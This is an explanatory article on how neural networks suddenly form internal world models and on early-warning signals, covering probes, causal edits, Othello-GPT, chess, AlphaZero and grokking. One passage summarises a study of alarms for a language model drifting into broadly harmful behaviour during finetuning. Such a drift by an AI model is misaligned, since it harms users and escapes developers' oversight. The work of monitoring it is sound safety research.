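# Sudden acquisition of internal world models in neural networks, and how to detect it early

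## What counts as a world model, a sudden change and a warning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters, which are tuned automatically on examples. Many networks learn to predict, for example, the next move in a game, the next turn of a taxi ride or the next word of a text. Some develop internal variables that track whatever produced the data, such as the position on the board or the layout of the streets, although they were not explicitly trained to do so. Researchers call such variables a world model. In some training runs, a world model forms within a short part of training, and the network's visible performance may change at the same time, much later, or hardly at all.

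When a network gains a new ability matters for AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that if a little more training can bring a new ability, tests on a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. A signal inside the network that changed before the behaviour did would help. Whether any signal does so depends a good deal on how we define a world model, a sudden change and a warning.

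### A lift with five floors

In an invented example, a lift serves five floors, and a machine logs "go" when the lift moves one floor in the direction it faces and "turn" when it reverses direction. The machine never records which floor the lift is on. The lift starts on floor 1, facing up, so after "go, go, turn, go" it is on floor 2, facing down. At each step the lift moves or turns at random, except that it has to turn when it is at the top facing up or at the bottom facing down.

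A network takes in the log so far and outputs a probability for each possible next entry. The loss is the penalty for bad predictions, here the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the entry that actually came next. Each training step takes a batch of logs, computes the loss and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. A network that gives each of the two entries a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693. Over a long log, the lift is forced to turn a fifth of the time, which makes "turn" 60 per cent of all entries. A network that has learned only this frequency has a loss of 0.673. The lowest possible loss is 0.555. To reach it, the network must distinguish forced turns from free choices, and whether a turn is forced depends on which floor the lift is on.

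The network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, in each layer between input and output, and these differ from one log to the next. Researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they can later examine the network as it was at step 1,000 or step 50,000.

A probe tests whether the activations carry a given fact, such as the floor. To build one, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand logs, records the activations at one layer together with the true floor, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the floor from the activations. The classifier is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, for each floor. If it predicts the right floor in 95 per cent of fresh logs, when guessing would be right in 20 per cent, that layer carries information about the floor. Barez and colleagues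 also advise fitting the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels as a control and subtracting its accuracy, because a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise.

### Correspondence and use

A world model in the full sense meets two conditions. Its variables correspond to the state or structure of an environment, and the network uses them to produce its outputs. A successful probe is evidence for the first condition only.

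Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, put correspondence into exact form. They cut the network at some layer into two halves, f₁ from the input to the activations and f₂ from the activations to the output. Let w be the state of the world (the real lift), α the process of observation that turns the world into data (the log), and φ a simple rule that maps the world to a reduced description (the floor number). The layer contains a world model if some simple function g of the activations satisfies

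g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In the example, applying the probe to the activations gives the same answer as looking at the lift. In practice the equation only needs to hold approximately. But the researcher must decide in advance which functions count as simple, for both g and φ. Otherwise the definition is empty, because a complicated enough g could compute the floor by itself.

Two further conditions rule out trivial successes. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function extracts the same description from the raw input. If the lift's log used "up" and "down" instead of "go" and "turn", the floor would be one plus the number of ups minus the number of downs. Because that sum is linear in the input, a linear probe would succeed whatever the training had achieved. Similarly, plain counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture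 of geography, so a map found inside a language model may come from those counts rather than from the model's own computation. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent", in a sense unrelated to suddenness, if no simple function recovers it from the output either. The lift's floor qualifies, since the ideal output shows only whether the next turn is forced and is identical on floors 2, 3 and 4.

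Good predictions are not enough to show that a network has a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

A separate test is needed to show that a network uses a fact, because it can encode the fact without using it. For example, one part of the activations may encode the floor while the rest of the network takes its input from the other part. A linear probe can combine thousands of activations, so it will nearly always find some simple fact about the world, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers can test for use with a causal intervention, in which they edit the activations and observe the output. When the lift is on floor 3 facing up, the network should give "go" a probability of one half. The researcher edits the activations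 until the probe's output is floor 5, and changes nothing else. If the network uses the floor, the probability of "go" drops to about zero. If the probability stays at one half, the probe may have found a by-product that the network doesn't use.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network from 2017 that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws a similar standard from philosophy, by which an internal correlate of something represents that thing only if the correlate plays a causal role in the system's behaviour and helps to explain the system's success.

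Barez and colleagues warn that interventions can also mislead. Erasing the floor from one layer may change nothing because the network holds a second copy elsewhere, and an edit that does change the output may also have disturbed other variables. A network can also combine a world model with crude rules of thumb, in which case the world model explains only part of the network's behavior.

### Four things called a phase transition

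The term "phase transition" comes from physics, where it describes changes such as water freezing at a definite temperature. In writing on neural networks it covers at least four kinds of event, each with a different quantity that varies. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, asks anyone who reports a sudden ability to name that quantity and to state how they scored success. Scoring with a pass mark can make steady progress look like a jump, and researchers who study language models disagree about how far this explains the jumps that have been reported.

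A change is sudden in **training time** when one network changes its structure or behaviour within a small part of a single training run. This is the sense that matters for early detection. Barez and colleagues use the term broadly here and do not assume that internal structure and behaviour change together, or that either changes discontinuously.

**Model size.** Researchers train a series of networks from small to large and find that the large ones can do a task which the small ones fail. The jump is between networks, not within a single one. Whether a jump appears may depend on the seed, the random number that fixes a network's initial parameters and often the order of its data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that on some tasks, networks differing only in seed fall into two clusters, one with good performance and one with poor. A series shows a breakthrough if it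 crosses from the poor cluster to the good one, but can look smooth if it stays within one cluster.

**Amount of data.** Given n examples, Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters. This distribution is called the posterior. As n passes a critical value, most of the probability can move from one region of settings to another. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, stress that this shift has a precise mathematical definition, which sudden changes during training lack. They hypothesize that a shift in the posterior underlies each sudden change in training, and support this with experiments on a very small network.

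In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculated such a shift for a single attention layer, the component a language model uses to combine information from different positions in a text. The layer's task was to copy the preceding item. At about 300 training examples, the most probable attention pattern switches abruptly from an even spread over all positions to one that favours the preceding item. In a simplified linear version, the copying pattern develops gradually. Ordinary training reproduced the transition. The calculation gives the most probable pattern given the data, but a training procedure may not reach that pattern, and the switch is perfectly sharp only in the limit of a very large system.

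**Task difficulty.** A trained model's performance can change suddenly as problems get harder. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, found that language models' accuracy on logic problems holds steady over some ranges of complexity, then falls steeply, eventually to chance. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported a similar collapse on puzzles, at a complexity that varied by model. Newer models have since overtaken those tested in both papers, so the thresholds are dated. Neither result is evidence about how an ability arises.

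### Onset and lead time

The onset of a change is the first checkpoint at which a stated measure passes a stated threshold and stays above it. Lead time is the number of training steps from the onset of a signal to the onset of the behaviour it is meant to predict. Suppose the lift network trains for 100,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000, and produces the invented figures below. "Forced turns predicted" means the share of forced turns that the network gives a probability of at least 0.9. Both measures stay high after step 6,000.

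| Training step | Probe accuracy for the floor | Forced turns predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 88% | 15% |
| 4,000 | 93% | 40% |
| 5,000 | 96% | 90% |
| 6,000 | 97% | 96% |

For the same network, the lead time depends on the thresholds chosen. With thresholds of 80 per cent for the probe and 90 per cent for behaviour, the onsets fall at steps 2,000 and 5,000, a lead time of 3,000 steps. Raising the probe's threshold to 95 per cent moves its onset to step 5,000 and reduces the lead time to zero. Lowering the behaviour threshold to 40 per cent instead reduces it to 2,000 steps.

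Published thresholds differ in this way. Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, date it to the first training step at which test accuracy exceeds 99 per cent. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98 per cent at three evaluations in a row, because accuracy can swing across the threshold.

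Checkpoint spacing can distort the measured lead just as much. With the original thresholds but a checkpoint only every 4,000 steps, the probe's onset moves to step 4,000 and the behaviour's to step 8,000, so the lead is 4,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, both onsets fall at step 5,000 and the lead is zero. If checkpoints are d steps apart, each onset may have come up to d steps earlier than measured, so the true lead can differ from the measured one by almost d in either direction. Even in the full table, where the measured lead is 3,000 steps, the true lead could be anywhere between 2,000 and 4,000.

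On a logarithmic time axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the lead becomes a factor of 2.5, and onsets at steps 20,000 and 50,000 would look just as far apart. The axis also affects how sudden the change looks. The climb in behaviour from 15 to 90 per cent takes 2,000 steps, which looks abrupt on a linear axis to 100,000 because it covers only 2 per cent of the width, but it covers 11 per cent of a logarithmic axis from 1,000 to 100,000. Run length matters too, since the same climb would have taken up a third of the run if training had stopped at step 6,000.

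The lead time of a warning is sometimes better described as a ratio than as a number of training steps. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small language models and found that an internal precursor passed its threshold at a median of 84 per cent of the time it took for the corresponding ability to appear. The gap in steps, by contrast, more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. A developer who has to decide when to halt a run still needs to know the gap in steps.

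### What a usable warning has to do

A signal may help explain a change afterwards, show it as it happens, or predict it. Only a signal that predicts the change is a warning, and it must pass four tests to be usable.

**It comes early enough.** Howe compared the precursor with a simple rule based on the training loss, across 30 runs that differed only in seed. Both ranked the runs almost perfectly by when the ability would arrive, with the same correlation of 0.977. But the precursor gave a median of 975 steps' notice, while the loss rule gave only 50 and so in effect detected a change already under way. An alarm can therefore correlate well with the timing of a change and still come too late to be useful. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests an alarm for a language model's shift towards broadly harmful behaviour during further training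 on a narrow set of examples. In the 24 runs with both an alarm and a dangerous turn, the alarm came before the turn in 4, at the turn in 16 and after it in 4, so the median lead was zero.

**It rarely fires falsely.** Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the model never gains the ability. Wang and colleagues had 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. Their most sensitive setting caught all 5, with a median lead of 1,774 steps, but also fired on 11 of the other 12. The setting they had chosen beforehand caught 4, with a lead of 1,068 steps, and fired on 6 of the 12. A lead time means little without its false-alarm rate, because a warning that always fires at step 1 has the longest possible lead. Howe deliberately blocked the ability in some runs, for instance by removing from the data the repetition it depends on. The precursor did not fire in those runs. In a second artificial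 language, where the precursor was useful for another purpose, it fired on all 10 blocked runs.

**A warning should hold across seeds.** When Wang and colleagues applied their chosen setting to runs from another group of seeds, it detected none of the runs that grokked. Howe notes that public language models are poorly suited to checking this because the suites Howe examined offer one run per configuration.

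**A warning does not require the finished network.** Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, because researchers take apart the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it, and apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. Even a threshold can depend on later results, for example when it is set at half the highest score a run ever reaches. Howe fixed every constant before scoring new runs, but other researchers had already identified the ability's precursor in earlier networks. Similarly, a researcher can fit the lift's probe afresh at each checkpoint without seeing the end of the run, but must first think to test for floors.

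## Board positions in game-playing networks

The lift in the invented example had ten possible states (five floors and two directions). Othello has 64 squares, and one move can change many of them, so it is a far harder test of whether a network will track the state behind its data. It has become the standard test case for world models.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Knowing who first played on a square is therefore not enough to tell who holds it now.

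### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small language model with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares start full), and each game is a sequence of these words. The input contains no board, colours or rules, so the model has to learn even that C4 lies next to B4 from the sequences.

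Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games. They then gave each network unfinished games and checked whether the move it rated most probable was legal. That move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the championship network, and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

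A network could in principle achieve such a score by memorising games. To rule this out, Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. They then tested the network on the missing quarter, and its error rate was 0.02 per cent. Different move orders can lead to the same board, so some of the test positions had probably come up in training, but the move sequences had not.

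Li and colleagues next fitted probes at every layer to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent, only slightly better than the roughly 27 per cent they reached on a network with random parameters. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer. Their error on the random network stayed above 25 per cent, so the probes were not computing the board by themselves.

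To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited it. They chose a position and a change to one square, such as turning a white disc black, then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed the new board. Later layers tended to restore the old board, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards. If the new board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal ones plus the legal ones that were missing. Over 1,000 positions, the edits cut the average count from 2.68 to 0.12. The count also fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where memorized games could not have supplied the right answers.

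### Why the linear probes failed

Linear probes can extract the board from Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on random games. This had seemed impossible because earlier probes used the labels "black" and "white". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced these with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. The accuracy of linear probes rose from 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

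Suppose the network stores a number m for one occupied square, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then given by the product mp, which is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

| About to move | Disc belongs to | p | m | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
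| Black | player about to move | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black | opponent | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | player about to move | −1 | +1 | white |
| White | opponent | −1 | −1 | black |

The disc is black when the product p × m is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, ap + bm + k, and to identify the colour it would need a positive score in both black rows and a negative score in both white rows. But the scores of the two black rows add up to 2k, because the terms in p and m cancel, and the scores of the two white rows add up to 2k for the same reason. No weights work, because k would have to be both positive and negative. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is presumably how the nonlinear probes succeeded. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the target is m itself, which a linear probe can extract directly.

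The relative code suits the task because the network predicts moves for both sides, and the same rules apply to each when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier moves, draw only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's. Their simpler edits, which added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method.

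A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe cannot extract this particular label. If someone had monitored Othello-GPT during training with a linear colour probe, they would have seen its accuracy go from about 73 per cent at the start to 80 per cent at the end, and they would have missed a nearly perfect model of the board.

Even 80 per cent is less than it sounds. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how much of the board one can predict from the moves alone while ignoring every flip, by recording only who placed a disc on each square and when. This baseline gets about 80 per cent of squares right. Garg's linear colour probe scored 74 per cent, below the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear "mine" and "theirs" probe scored 99 per cent. Garg expresses such results as a share of the available headroom,

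(probe score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline),

which comes to 92 per cent for the relative labels. Anyone who tracks a probe through training needs the same baseline, since a rise to 80 per cent on this task could come from a record of past moves.

### A board or a bag of heuristics

One objection is that Othello-GPT learned a great many local rules rather than a general procedure for playing out a game. One such rule might be that if a player has just taken C4, D4 holds an opposing disc and E4 holds one of the player's own, then D4 changes hands. A few thousand rules of this kind could cover most positions. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues gave the objection its name in a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*.

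There is good evidence that the network implements the rules of Othello. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that Lin's group traced one rule from start to finish. A neuron in an early layer fires after a move that traps discs, and its output changes the owner of those discs in the network's representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron to find which combinations of squares make it fire. Neurons that detect trapped discs cluster in layers 5 and 6.

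The edits rule out a network that maps move sequences directly to next moves, the kind of reliance on surface statistics that Beckmann and Queloz also reject for Othello-GPT. They do not settle the matter, although people often cite them as if they did, because a collection of local rules that take the board code as input would pass the same test. These rules would pass even on unreachable boards, since each one depends on only a few squares.

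A better reply is that the two descriptions are compatible. A network has a world model if its internal variables correspond to the world and it uses them, however it calculates them. The rule that Lin's group traced updates the board representation itself.

The objection is stronger late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, and increasingly so towards the end, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that when few empty squares are left, simpler tests are enough, such as whether a square is empty and has the player's discs around it. Editing the network's internal board still changed its moves in late positions, so the network seems to combine the board with shortcuts.

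The other is the championship network. Cao and colleagues cite tests in which it treated the same board differently depending on the opening that led to it, and produced mostly invalid games when testers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had already done worse on this network, where their lowest error was 9.4 per cent.

The dispute also affects whether we should expect the network's representation of the board to appear suddenly. If the network learns its rules independently, one or a few at a time, the representation should become more accurate gradually, whereas a single general procedure could appear all at once. The studies of finished networks do not show which happened.

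### More networks and more rules

Later work has shown that other networks also represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When they had to predict two moves in a row, they failed in roughly 3 to 6 per cent of cases. Yuan and Søgaard also looked for linear maps between the networks' activations, and found that the networks encode the board in very similar ways. This similarity is evidence that the activations correspond to the board, but not that the networks use this information to predict moves.

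In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) edited the board representations of networks that had learned two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the outermost two trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear and a player may move next to any disc of their own. Probes fitted on ordinary Othello worked nearly as well for editing the network's representation of the board in the variant game as probes fitted on the variant itself.

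A third variant kept the rules but scrambled the vocabulary, so that each word stood for a different square. The directions for corresponding squares in the two versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). A single rotation of the whole space raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. The network had learned one board layout and represented it in two sets of coordinates. This counts against the idea that its rules are tied to particular words, though it could still compute a shared board using many local rules.

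Cao and colleagues studied the rules of the game rather than board positions. They sorted illegal moves into three classes: a disc on an occupied square, a disc that traps no opposing discs, and a move that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes at layer 5 accurately separated legal from illegal moves and could tell the three classes apart. The team also tried a detector that needs no labels. It measures the distance between the activations at successive moves and looks for a change in that distance around each move. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, the detector ranked the illegal move higher about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The method reached about 75 per cent when applied to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler components.

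This result is modest for an early-warning method, but useful. Developers who don't know what to probe for would have to rely on methods that don't need labels, and here such a method did much worse than probes on a network whose world model was already understood.

Cao and colleagues also found that late in a game the network puts up to 7.1 per cent of its probability on illegal moves. This is compatible with the 0.01 per cent reported in 2022, which counted only the most probable move.

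### How abruptly the board appears

All these Othello results come from networks that had finished training. A brief literature search found no study that probes Othello-GPT at closely spaced checkpoints, although one may exist. Li and colleagues plotted probe accuracy by layer and probe size, adapting a plot from AlphaZero research that used training time instead of probe size. Researchers have, however, measured a network trained on Manhattan taxi rides at a series of checkpoints.

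For Othello, the nearest substitute for following one network through training is to compare networks trained on different amounts of data. When Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2 from scratch on 2,000 random games, its error was 49.2 per cent. The error fell to 26.8 per cent with 20,000 games, 13.6 per cent with 200,000, 10.4 per cent with 2 million and below 0.1 per cent with the full set. The apparent jump at the last step is weak evidence that a model of the board appears suddenly, because each figure comes from a separate network, there are no results between 2 million games and the full set, and the error measures moves rather than knowledge of the board.

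Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, came closer to tracking change over the course of training. They trained networks of one, two, four and eight layers for 600,000 steps to predict records of human checkers games one character at a time. At eight checkpoints, they had each network write 100 games, then counted the games without errors and the legal moves in each game before its first error.

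| Training step | Eight layers: valid games | Eight layers: legal moves in 100 games | Two layers: valid games | Two layers: legal moves in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 189 | 0% | 125 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1,034 | 0% | 256 |
| 5,000 | 33% | 3,482 | 0% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 54% | 3,913 | 0% | 1 |
| 50,000 | 86% | 4,595 | 0% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 91% | 4,576 | 0% | 7 |
| 300,000 | 99% | 4,733 | 6% | 367 |
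| 600,000 | 100% | 4,808 | 93% | 4,693 |

The share of valid games is a strict measure, because one wrong character makes a whole game invalid. It misses early progress in the eight-layer network, which at step 1,000 had not completed a valid game but already produced over a fifth of its final number of legal moves. Strict scoring does not explain the two-layer network's jump in the same way, because that network's count of legal moves also rose steeply, from 367 to 4,693. It is impossible to tell whether that rise was sudden, because it occurred between the last two checkpoints, which are 300,000 steps apart, half the entire run.

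Joshi and colleagues probed only the trained networks, but their results cast doubt on using probes as an early warning. The two-layer network wrote valid games 93 per cent of the time, yet probes for its board reached only 79 per cent, against 76 per cent with random parameters. Probes of an eight-layer network trained on random games reached 87 per cent, the best score in the study, although that network produced very few valid games. Probe scores would therefore have given little warning that the first network could write valid games, and would have suggested an ability that the second mostly lacked. The strict scoring may explain some of this mismatch, and without edits nobody knows whether either network used the information the probes could extract.

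*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the Othello results to a network trained on chess transcripts. Linear probes recovered the board, and edits based on those probes changed the network's play. Again, the published evidence covers only the fully trained network.

In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human games to output the exact position after every move. On new human games, accuracy largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters. On random legal games of the same length, differences between designs persisted up to the largest size tested, about 43 million. These results compare networks of different sizes, but they suggest a problem for measurements over time as well. A network that appears to track the whole board on familiar games may still fail on unfamiliar ones,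 so the point at which it appears to acquire a board model depends on the test positions.

### AlphaZero over a million steps

The most detailed time course comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero receives the board as input, so it isn't directly comparable to Othello-GPT. The input is oriented toward the player about to move, which gives AlphaZero something close to the "mine" and "yours" code that Othello-GPT had to develop. Researchers can instead track how AlphaZero learns concepts about the position, such as which side has more valuable pieces or whether a king is safe.

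*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) followed AlphaZero's training for a million steps. The researchers fitted linear probes at every layer and at many checkpoints, always on positions from human games, so that changes in AlphaZero's own play could not affect the test. Many concepts were hard to extract from any layer until around step 32,000, after which probe accuracy rose rapidly.

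The researchers also asked which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of who would win. Material, the total value of the pieces, began to matter by step 2,000, and the network learned most of material's importance between steps 10,000 and 30,000. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) predicted little of the estimate before step 32,000.

AlphaZero's choice of opening moves changed at about the same time. For the first 25,000 steps, the network spread its probability almost evenly over all possible first moves. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000 it adopted the standard human openings. It took up the most popular of them, moving the king's pawn two squares, within about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of training. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games of a match against the version from step 16,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author,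 judged from the games that the earlier version had only a crude grasp of piece values and the later version had a solid one.

A change in the training settings cannot explain the timing. According to McGrath and colleagues' 2021 preprint, the learning rate stayed constant until step 100,000. Self-play may have contributed. AlphaZero learns from games played by recent versions of itself, so a small improvement leads to better data, which can speed up the next improvement. A network that learns from a fixed set of games lacks this feedback.

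McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to acquire the concepts before it could recognise good openings. Material began to gain importance about 15,000 steps before the openings changed, which fits that order. But the periods overlap, and most of the other concepts became readable only around step 32,000, when the openings were already shifting, so the probes as a group detected the change only as it happened. The researchers did not edit the network to test whether the concepts caused the new openings. Every run they report learned to play well, so there is no way to estimate how often such a signal would give a false alarm.

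Some probe scores fell later in training. Threats, as calculated by the conventional chess program Stockfish, became harder to extract from AlphaZero's network as it grew stronger, perhaps because the network had begun to represent threats differently. It would have been a mistake to interpret the falling score as a lost ability.

When AlphaZero was trained again from different seeds, the concepts developed in much the same way, but its choice of openings varied. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of around 90 per cent, while the other two strongly favoured the other reply. Probing the concepts might have revealed that a burst of opening knowledge was under way, but it could not have revealed which openings AlphaZero would choose.

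## A modular-addition circuit that forms before test accuracy jumps

The AlphaZero probes tracked concepts that researchers had chosen in advance, but did not show how the network computed its moves. Researchers have worked out almost the whole computation in small networks that learn modular arithmetic, so they can follow its parts from the start of training. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3 because the count restarts after 12. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses a clock with 97 positions, numbered 0 to 96.

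### A million steps to generalize

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its name. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, on equations such as 5 + 95 = 3 modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. They trained the network on a random share of all possible equations and tested it on the rest, which is like filling in the gaps in a table.

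Their best-known run used division modulo 97 and trained on half of the roughly 9,300 equations. The network got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so anyone watching it would have concluded that the network was getting worse.

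The delay depends heavily on the share of data used for training. When networks trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the equations in a task that combines permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to reach 99 per cent test accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger shares, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. On the formula x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the equations.

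### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their main network was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, updating the parameters once per epoch. They used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update.

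The network turns numbers into angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes an angle of k × a/113 of a full turn, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them then multiply these values together, which yields the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

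Full turns make no difference to an angle, so the remainder after division by 113 comes out automatically. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c, with angle C, a score of

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C,

which is largest when C equals A + B.

Take 50 + 70 = 120, which is 7 modulo 113, at frequency 14. For 50, the product 14 × 50 = 700 leaves a remainder of 22, so the angle is 22/113 of a turn, or 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940. For 70, the remainder is 76 and the angle is 242.1 degrees, with cosine −0.468 and sine −0.884. The formulas give

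cos(A + B) = 0.341 × (−0.468) − 0.940 × (−0.884) ≈ 0.67

sin(A + B) = 0.940 × (−0.468) + 0.341 × (−0.884) ≈ −0.74.

These correspond to an angle of 312.2 degrees. The number 7 has the same angle, since 14 × 7 = 98 and 98/113 of a turn is 312.2 degrees, so the answer 7 gets the maximum score of 1.

A single frequency leaves very little margin. The wrong answer 15 is eight places away from 7, and eight places at frequency 14 come to 112/113 of a turn, so 15 scores 0.998. The network solves this by adding up five frequencies, which agree only at the right answer. With equal weights, the scores are:

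| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer has a higher total than 23, so the right one wins easily.

Causal interventions are part of the evidence that the network works this way. The circuit uses ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed only those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more runs with other seeds learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

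Other networks may solve the task differently. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) cites 2023 work in which changing the initial parameters and the architecture led to qualitatively different algorithms for modular addition.

### Two losses and three phases

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could check how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, both computed by editing the network's output scores.

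**Restricted loss** is the loss computed from only a constant and the parts of the output that belong to the five key frequencies. It is low when the circuit alone can give the right answers.

**Excluded loss** does the reverse, removing the five key frequencies and keeping the rest. Nanda and colleagues measured it on the training data, where a network can succeed either by memorizing or by calculating. Excluded loss stays low if the network has memorized its answers and is high if it relies on the circuit.

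The two measures divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

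For 8,000 epochs, the network gradually shifts from stored answers to calculated ones, while the ordinary loss curves show almost no sign of the change. The circuit doesn't yet help on unseen pairs because the memorizing part of the network still adds high scores to wrong answers. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes that part and test accuracy jumps. The jump comes at the end of a gradual process, but the total size of the parameters falls faster during cleanup, and the parameters concentrate sharply on a few frequencies.

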